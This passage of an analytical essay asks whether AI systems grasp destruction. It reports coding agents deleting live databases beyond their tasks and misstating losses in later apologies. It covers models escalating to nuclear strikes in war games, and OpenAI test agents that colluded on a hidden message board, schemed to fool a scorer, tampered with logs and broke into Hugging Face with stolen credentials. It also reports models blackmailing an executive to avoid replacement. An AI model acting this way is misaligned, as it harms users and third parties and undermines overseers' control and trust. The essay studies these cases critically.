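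The preview and live versions of SaaStr's app shared one database, although SaaStr had assumed they were separate. All Replit apps worked this way at the time, according to a company announcement that PulseAugur reproduces. The agent was therefore doing development work, in which wiping a database is routine, on the only live copy of the records.

### Nine seconds in April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use to keep track of reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published his account the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by his account this is what happened:

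1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in some login credentials.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.
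4. It sent Railway a single command, which identified the volume only by a string of characters beginning "3d2c42fb". The volume held the live database.

Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest other copy that Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. A harmless command to delete a disposable test volume would have looked the same except for the string identifying the volume.

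Railway recovered the data in this case too. Abdelwahab says so on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and adds that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes. Both men had a business interest in who was blamed. They agree about the command but disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gives its holder full control, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose.

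*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his database while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Crane mentions a Cursor user who lost a dissertation after asking for help finding duplicate articles.

### Concept, facts or neither

Neither Replit's agent nor Crane's was attacking anyone, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They may have deleted the data because they lacked the concept of destruction. An agent without that concept could have every relevant fact available, including that the database was live and that rental firms depended on it, and still treat the deletion like any other step.

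An agent may also have had the concept of destruction but lacked the facts, like the demolition firm that misread an address. It may, for example, have mistaken the live volume for a test copy. Or it may have had both the concept and the facts, but neither guided what it did. This happens with people too. Someone who knows that her friend has given up drinking may still pour him wine because she is filling everybody's glass.

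Abdelwahab treats two of these explanations as one when he writes that a person knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things, whereas an agent often doesn't, "or has a model of it that's wrong". The difference matters because the remedies differ. A clear label on the volume would help an agent that lacked the facts, but not one that failed to understand what the label implied, or one that understood it and carried on anyway.

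A tester could tell the explanations apart by rerunning the task with harmless copies of the data:

| Test | Agent lacks the concept | Agent lacks the facts | Agent has both, but they don't guide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State all the facts and ask which deletions would do serious harm | Wrong answers on unfamiliar cases | Right answers | Right answers |
| Put the facts where the agent will read them during the task | It still deletes | It stops | It still deletes |
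| Read the agent's log from before the deletion | Facts about who needs the data play no part | It takes the data for a test copy, or never finds out | It notes that the data are live and goes ahead |

Real results would probably be harder to interpret. An agent that deletes without checking may have only a weak grasp of the concept, since anyone who properly understood the importance of live data would want to know whether the data were live. A log can also omit what led the model to act.

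The public record includes no such log for Lemkin's agent. The agent gave exact numbers of records afterwards, so they were probably in text or files it could read, and it may have had many of the facts. The broken freeze suggests that the agent failed to act on an instruction, unless the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was processing, as can happen in a long session. But this shows only that the agent was unreliable at following rules, which is a different failing from not understanding what the rules protect.

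The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If so, it lacked the crucial fact that the deletion would affect more than staging. In the same message, it quoted its rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested.

Replit began separating development databases from live ones, and Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours so that the user can undo it. These measures help regardless of what the agent understands, but they cover only the kinds of damage the companies anticipated.

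### What an apology is worth

Crane presents his agent's message as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing". The Daily WTF says it is not a confession. A commenter in the forum thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* says that users who ask a coding agent why it did something misunderstand how it works.

The critics have a good point, because a language model answers such a question by continuing a transcript that already contains the command, the missing data, the rules and the user's complaint. Lemkin's question contained the charge, which the agent repeated almost word for word. A model that had deleted nothing could presumably write an equally moving apology from the same transcript. This would be easy to test by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If readers could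 not tell the two apologies apart, neither would be evidence of what had led to the deletion.

The agents also misstated the losses in their apologies. Both described what they had done as irreversible, but both databases were recovered. Replit's agent said it had destroyed months of work, but SaaStr says the project was nine days old, though the contacts themselves may have taken longer to collect. The agent's score of 95 out of 100 was therefore probably based on mistakes about how much Lemkin had lost and whether he could get it back, two of the main things that make a deletion destructive. Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge what the agent told him.

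The apologies are slight evidence that these agents had some concept of destruction. Once the outcome was in the transcript, Replit's agent distinguished live data from a development database and described users who could no longer reach the platform. But it is possible to describe a concept well and still be bad at applying it.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap between describing a concept and applying it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades made to look like real villages. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme. When asked, it recognises that the word does not rhyme.

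Mancoridis and colleagues begin with the question of why exams work for people. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only if her interpretation is *c*. A model has Potemkin understanding if

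*f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in the keystone, but *f* ≠ *c*.

For most of the study, the keystone was a definition. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, generate new ones, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

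They also ran two tests in which the models graded their own work. The first tested for incoherence: a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, correctly described two people as third cousins and then disagreed with its own answer.

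| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Incoherence | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The figures for generating and editing are the share of wrong answers. In the other columns, 1 means the models did no better than guessing, so the overall figure of 0.55 for classifying means they got just over a quarter of the questions wrong.

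These are high failure rates for models that had just given correct definitions, but it is less clear that they show a kind of misunderstanding no human could have. Plenty of students can recite a definition that they cannot use. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that she understood it, so they also tried a stricter keystone that required some correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. The researchers answer the objection that people might fail the same tasks by giving examples of mistakes that somebody who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people on the same questions would have been a stronger reply.

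The definition is also so strict that a single wrong answer makes *f* differ from *c*, so the test cannot distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip. For example, a poet who writes a bad rhyme when she is tired, and recognizes it as bad the next morning, has not misunderstood rhyme.

The rates may not apply to current models, since all the models in the study are well over a year old. Developers trained three of them, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to reason at length before answering. This seems to have made them more coherent. They scored 0.16, 0.03 and 0.04, much better than GPT-4o, but they did no better on self-grading (0.66, 0.66 and 0.50). Claude Opus 4.6, the much newer model that deleted Crane's database, also stated a rule correctly after failing to apply it. However, this is a single case, and by then the model had learned the result of the deletion.

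The incoherence test did not include destruction among its 32 concepts, but it would be quite easy to adapt. A tester could stop an agent just before it deleted something, then show the same model the command in a separate query. The query would include the facts about who used the data but not the result of the command. If the model predicted serious damage, and the agent had those same facts when it issued the command, then the agent had what it needed to foresee the damage and did not use it. If the model identified no problem with the command, a fluent apology later would not be evidence that it understood the damage.

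## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Railway restored Crane's database within three days, but nobody can restore a city after a nuclear attack. So if language models understand destruction, that understanding ought to affect what they do in a nuclear crisis. Researchers study this with war games, in which players act as governments and choose moves in an invented conflict. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he worries that strategists already ask such models for advice.

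### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three language models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers, which Payne modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went like this:

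1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would really do, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both moves at once. Territory shifted towards the side with the more aggressive move, and a large enough lead won the game.

The models wrote out their reasoning at each stage, about 780,000 words in all.

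The models chose their moves from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. At the nuclear levels, an accident had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing the chosen move with a more aggressive one.

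The table shows how often each model reached four levels in its 14 games (a game against itself counts twice).

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | Tactical strike or higher (450+) | Threat to cities or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

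Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, but this figure appears to include every move scored at 450 or more. Two of those moves, scored at 850 and 950, are threats, and he mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a weapon. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary from his university, King's College London, describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes. The share of games in which a weapon was used may therefore be below 95%.

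All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

No model chose any of the eight concessions during the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

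GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of a tactical strike 17% of the time and lost to both rivals. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of them. These percentages are rough because there were only 21 games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed.

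### Older and newer models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, larger game with older models. Copies of the same model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action for how much it escalated the conflict.

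All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began with no attack or dispute, and they tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks were rare in most cases. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 per run in the neutral scenario, about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

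*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar escalation in 12 more recent models. The models in Payne's tournament used nuclear weapons far more often than those in Rivera's study, but Payne's scenarios started with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, so the difference may not mean that newer models are more willing to use nuclear weapons.

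Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of a game. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of its answers, but none recommended use in more than 1.9%. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2. Their figures are not directly comparable, because a player in a long game has many chances to use nuclear weapons, but the low rate of recommended use here is some evidence against a general preference for nuclear use in such models.

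Newer models produce clearly more coherent reasoning than GPT-4-Base did. GPT-4-Base's stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." In another simulation, it gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its private reasoning and then started peace negotiations. Incoherence could easily explain its strikes. The newer models write about credibility, deception and their own weaknesses as strategists do, so their choices need another explanation.

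### Reasons for using the bomb

One of Payne's scenarios is a dispute over rare-earth minerals in which the side holding more territory at the end of turn 15 wins all the mining permits. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on turn 15. It wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous and could invite retaliation, but the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. The passage compares the risk of retaliation with losing, but includes nothing about the people near the target or whether mining rights are worth a nuclear attack.

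In the reasoning that Payne quotes, Claude observed in one game that further escalation "risks catastrophic outcomes", then ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes because rivals around the world would otherwise see that pressure worked. Gemini threatened to launch everything at its enemy's population centres and added that the two sides would "either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 came closest to considering the victims when it restricted its planned strikes to military targets, "explicitly avoiding population centers". None of the quoted passages contains an estimate of how many people would die or a description of what the survivors would have left.

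These passages are a tiny part of 780,000 words, and Payne picked them to illustrate theories of strategy. He reports how often the models referred to credibility (9.2 times a game for Claude, 6.8 for Gemini and 4.1 for GPT-5.2) but gives no count of references to deaths or permanent loss. He has published the full results, so somebody could count these.

The instructions also shaped the reasoning. Payne asked the models to rate their opponent's credibility every turn, so they could be expected to discuss it. The briefings give much more detail about what a leader would lose by backing down, such as allies, minerals or the survival of the regime, than about what a nuclear strike would do, which they barely cover. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing stated that the window for a first strike was "closing rapidly", and Gemini explained its choice by saying that "the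 window for preemptive action is closing".

A model's written reasons may not reveal what produced its choice, as with the coding agents' apologies. Rivera and colleagues give the same warning about their models' explanations. Payne's models at least wrote their assessments before choosing their moves, but that does not prove the assessments determined the moves.

### A move in a game

The models may handle nuclear war as a move in a game without grasping what it destroys. This interpretation would fit the no-recognition argument, and it is supported by the mining dispute and by the way the models dealt with accidents. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the model responsible had information showing that the escalation was unintended. Payne prompted the models to consider revealing this, but none ever told its opponent that a move had been a mistake. A leader who understood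 that millions might die over a misunderstanding would have a strong reason to tell the other side.

Other choices fit this reading less well. The scoring favoured the more aggressive move, so a player who cared only about territory had good reason to choose the top of the escalation ladder. Only one model ever chose to, and only once. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them. In the scenario that urged a first strike, it began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because acting on faulty intelligence "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". The models therefore treated destroying cities as different in kind from a strike on a battlefield. They may have been following a convention of strategic writing, but that convention exists because of what nuclear attacks do to cities.

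Payne concludes that the models are reluctant to resort to total annihilation, whereas people since 1945 have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. This would be a partial grasp of destruction, as in the examples of the dog and the baby. The models seem to register the end of a whole society but to treat the loss of a town or an army as part of bargaining.

### Did the models know it was only a game?

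A person can understand nuclear war and still drop a nuclear bomb in a computer game, because she knows that nobody will die. The models in Payne's tournament may also have treated the crises as games, since they played "State Alpha" against "State Beta" in numbered turns. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its position as a player would, writing that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)".

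Rivera and colleagues partly tested this idea. They normally told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. In another version, they said it was purely a simulation with no impact on human lives. If the models had been holding back for fear of hurting someone, the second version should have made them more violent. Average escalation did not change significantly in any of the three models they tested this way, and GPT-3.5 may even have taken fewer violent actions.

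That is some evidence against the idea that the models escalated because they thought the crisis wasn't real. One would also expect it from models that never connected their moves with human lives. But the models could already have guessed from the nations' colour names ("Red", "Purple") that they were in a game, in which case they learned nothing new from the extra sentence. The models also date from 2023, and current ones would probably be better at spotting a test.

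The rewards are a more convincing explanation, at least for Payne's results. The game recorded territory and military forces but did not score deaths, so a side could destroy its opponent's capital and still win. Fixed deadlines made this worse, because a strike on the last turn brought no retaliation, fallout or famine. GPT-5.2 won the mining permits by bombing, and the game ended before the consequences arrived. The strike was good play under those rules, so we can learn little from it about what GPT-5.2 would advise a real government, which would have to face the consequences.

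The low rate of nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues fits this explanation, since their questions offered nothing to win. When they added sentences to some versions saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often.

One of their results casts doubt on the idea that the models were weighing up the destruction. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the rest of the scenario was the same and a bomb does as much damage whoever drops it. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be good strategy, and a country with a weak army might have more need of nuclear threats. The models may also have been predicting what North Korea would do rather than working out what it should do.

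### Strategists, players and Günther Anders

Human strategists also discuss nuclear war in terms of credibility and resolve. Payne remarks that some of Gemini's reasoning could have come from a book by Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote about threats as a form of bargaining. The models have presumably read a lot of this literature, and a person who writes in its style may know very well what a bomb does. Kahn was notorious for his detachment, yet his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. The passages quoted from the models don't estimate how many people would die or how long the damage would last.

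There is some evidence that people are more cautious than the models. Rivera and colleagues cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of their paper, in which people tended to take more cautious or conciliatory actions than the models did. They also cite John Emery's 2021 history of war games in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Emery found that games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, and he thought that human players held back when the game made them feel the weight of the decision. His title, *Moral choices without moral language*, suggests that people can act on moral grounds without mentioning them. If so, expected deaths may also affect a model's choice even when its explanation doesn't mention them.

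The most direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which put 214 national security experts and simulated teams of language models through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The study's own summary is milder: the two groups largely agreed at a high level but differed significantly in particular actions. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have stopped where the models did not. Oddly, describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models chose, although these models are now old.

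Payne tested no human players, so nobody knows how many people would have resorted to bombing on turn 15 to get the mining permits. Some surely would have if they had thought of it as a game.

The philosopher Günther Anders doubted that anyone can fully grasp destruction on this scale. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he argued that people's ability to make things has outgrown their ability to imagine and feel the results. He thought we can kill thousands but picture perhaps ten of the dead and mourn only one. A bomber crew may know the population of the city below to the nearest thousand, but the number does not affect them as a single death would.

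If Anders is right, a model that fails to picture the end of a society fails at something people can't do either, and it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a general. But this resemblance to us is no reason to think machines will be safe. Anders was trying to explain how decent people could build and maintain weapons that might kill everyone, and he thought this failure of imagination was the chief danger of the age.

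People can partly close the gap by starting from a loss they can imagine. John Hersey's 1946 report on Hiroshima followed six survivors, and many readers learned more from those six than from the casualty figures. Payne suggests that restraint since 1945 may rest partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, and that models lack the fear. But language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about the bomb, including survivors' accounts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent asked whether associations particular to one language could strengthen restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models in that study recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

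The cause of this result is uncertain. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may contain fewer recommendations to use them, and a model could copy that pattern without taking victims into account. But if the same model avoids using nuclear weapons in one language and not in another, its choices in English do not reliably measure everything it has learned about nuclear war.

### A fairer test

A test of whether models understand what nuclear weapons destroy should vary what people would lose while keeping the strategic situation the same. In the mining dispute, a tester could offer two targets of equal military value, one beside an evacuated town and the other beside a town of 60,000 people. A model that chose between them at random would be ignoring the loss. If the model chose the target beside the empty town, the tester could make the other target slightly more useful and see how much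 territory the model would give up to spare the people. Other versions could place the region's only hospital in the town or specify that the residents will leave that evening.

The tester could also vary the briefing. Half the models would read only about allies and credibility, as Payne's did, and the other half would also read what a strike would do to the town. If only the second group held back, the models would have the relevant knowledge but need a reminder to use it. The tester could also question the first group about the strike in a separate conversation, as with the coding agents. A good answer would not show whether the model was playing to win or was unmoved by what it knew. Some philosophers would call being unmoved a failure of understanding too.

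To separate those two, the tester would have to change the game. Play should continue after the deadline, with refugees, ruined harvests and a population to feed, and the score should reflect how people fared. The material could look more like a real request for advice, with documents and named places instead of State Alpha and numbered turns. No version will completely convince a model that is good at recognising tests, so the tester should compare more and less realistic versions of the same decision. If a model bombs the town in the obvious game and spares it in the realistic one, it was probably treating the first as only a game.

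Tests also need to let the models decline to choose. Payne's ladder allowed surrender, but it had no option to decline to advise on a nuclear attack or to insist that a person decide. Jensen and colleagues recorded refusals, which were rare, and repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra answer. When they asked a model the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, so any such test needs many repetitions.

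Finally, people should play the same versions as the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used a suitable design, giving six recent models the same reading material and choices as students in simulated international crises. With human scores for the two towns, researchers could distinguish a failure specific to machines from the one Anders thought all humans share.

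## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The models in the war games may only have been playing, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. The agents were taking a test at the time, which Hugging Face had no part in running.

OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August and give detailed accounts of the attack. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts containing the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked, which is much better evidence than a coding agent's apology after the event.

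### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve secret data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, with some of its usual safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

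Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Events went roughly like this:

1. On 8 July, agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and by the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
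2. Within hours they had worked out what the flags must be. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. They started looking for ways to fool it.
3. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board.
4. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. They copied private data and four private code repositories.
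5. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

The agents were trying to fool a check that did not exist. According to METR, OpenAI never examined how agents had obtained their flags, so they could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night. This is an example of jagged intelligence, because the agents were capable enough to break into a well-defended company but were wrong about the rules of their own test.

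METR used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
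| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 seemed to be mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR's account is more convincing, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. Neither account mentions any wish to hurt Hugging Face.

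### What the agents wrote about the attack

The transcripts are strong evidence against Fortune's (2026) claim that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Fortune's article appeared in late July, before either report came out. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack and thought that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", and he may well have been right about that.

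The agents also seem to have known that the company was real. One described its find as part of a "massive real HF security breach". Another considered sending the owner of a private dataset a polite email asking for access, from a system that the agents had broken into. It worried that emailing a "real researcher" might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), so it asked for consent on the message board. A second agent vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

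Other agents gave reasons for carrying on. One acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. METR concludes that ethical doubts rarely limited what the agents did.

One agent, however, decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another found a key that would have let it reboot or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. Its restraint is the clearest sign in the published reasoning that an agent had some concept of destruction, since it seems to have recognized that deleting a working machine is worse than looking around inside it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but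 none did. One remarked that there was no user to notify, and another that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

The reasoning that METR quotes is mostly about scope, ethics and the scorer, and very little of it is about what Hugging Face would lose or the people who kept private work there. Perhaps the agents knew that the attack was forbidden without understanding why, like a planner that knows only that police come when a building is occupied. If so, the no-recognition argument would fit them well.

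However, the agents reasoned fluently about losses to other agents. Some risked their own chance of passing the test by running experiments that could help only the others. When one hesitated, another urged it to go ahead because the result "saves hundreds". The hesitating agent weighed its large remaining budget against "fairness" and the experiment's "high value to many", and decided to keep its promise, though METR is not sure that it ran the experiment. A system that can reason like this has some grasp of what it means for others to depend on something and lose it, even if only a test score was at stake. The agents rarely applied that understanding to people at Hugging Face. This fits the no-concern argument better, although "no concern" is too strong for agents that vetoed an email and spared some machines.

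All of this evidence has weaknesses. The finding that agents knew they were doing something unintended comes from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. As in the war games, the agents' written reasoning may not have produced their actions, although these agents wrote it before they acted. Many tried to tamper with the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

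METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI partly answers the first question. It reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had sometimes earned reward by getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and had done so more often as training went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit.

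### Harm as the price of a goal

The attack cannot show how much the agents' view of the harm affected their choices, because nobody varied the harm and compared what the agents did. Controlled experiments can make that comparison.

In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the messages that an executive is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. So believing that it was in a test does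 not explain this model's behavior. The scenario was contrived, though, and gave the models few other options, and these models are now old.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, treat such blackmail as one example of a more general choice, in which a model must either do some harm to keep its goal or refuse and lose it. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on twelve goals and six categories of harm, graded by severity.

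First they had the model compare the goals two at a time, saying which would be worse to lose, and then compare the harms, saying which was more severe. Its answers were very orderly. A single scale of importance matched 99% of its comparisons between goals, and a single scale of severity matched 98% of those between harms. The rankings ran sensibly from short delays up to 100 deaths. The researchers then put the model in conflicts between a goal and a harm, and tested whether its choices followed a simple rule:

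log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ *a* + *b* × (importance of the goal) − *c* × (severity of the harm)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to some of the conflicts. The rule explained over half of the variation in the others.

This result is more interesting than a blackmail rate because it shows that the model's judgement of severity affects its choices. The model leaned more towards refusing as the harm got worse, and more towards causing the harm as the goal became more important. A system like this recognises harm and gives it some weight, but an important enough goal can outweigh it. The agent that spared Hugging Face's machines while using its stolen credentials looks more like the Qwen model than like the debt collector, who gave the woman's loss no weight when he dropped the vase.

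Jaipersaud and Creager also divide the usual rate of harmful actions into two parts:

P(harm) = P(the model settles the conflict) × P(harm, given that it does)

Suppose that an agent does harm in 5 runs out of 100. It may have reached a decision about the conflict in every run and refused in 95, which would be fairly reassuring. Or it may have reached a decision in only 10 runs and chosen harm in half of them. In their simulated mailbox, where the model had to use tools to find the facts, harm rates were low mostly because runs ended without a decision. An agent better at finding the facts might therefore do more harm with the same preferences. Their findings apply to a single model much weaker than those in the July attack, so its particular trade-offs may not carry over.

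The same division would help interpret one of OpenAI's most encouraging results. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models compromised computer systems outside the scope of their ExploitGym task. When it added the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it had been, though OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If the models saw an opportunity to break in and turned it down, they already understood enough, and the reminder led them to act on that understanding. But if they gave up sooner and never found the opportunity, we learn little from the result about what they understood or cared about.

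### Does the attack point to an existential threat?

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, thinks the public has completely misunderstood the attack. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he calls existential risk from AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and compares it to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow. He accepts that AI systems, like many products, can do a lot of damage, and he wants reasonable controls on them. But he objects to describing them as having intentions. He says OpenAI removed the safety controls, as someone might cut a car's brake line to see what happens, and then ran the test incompetently and negligently. He describes the thousand agents as one program running many times, and calls the idea that they collaborated "ridiculous" and the idea that they broke out "completely false".

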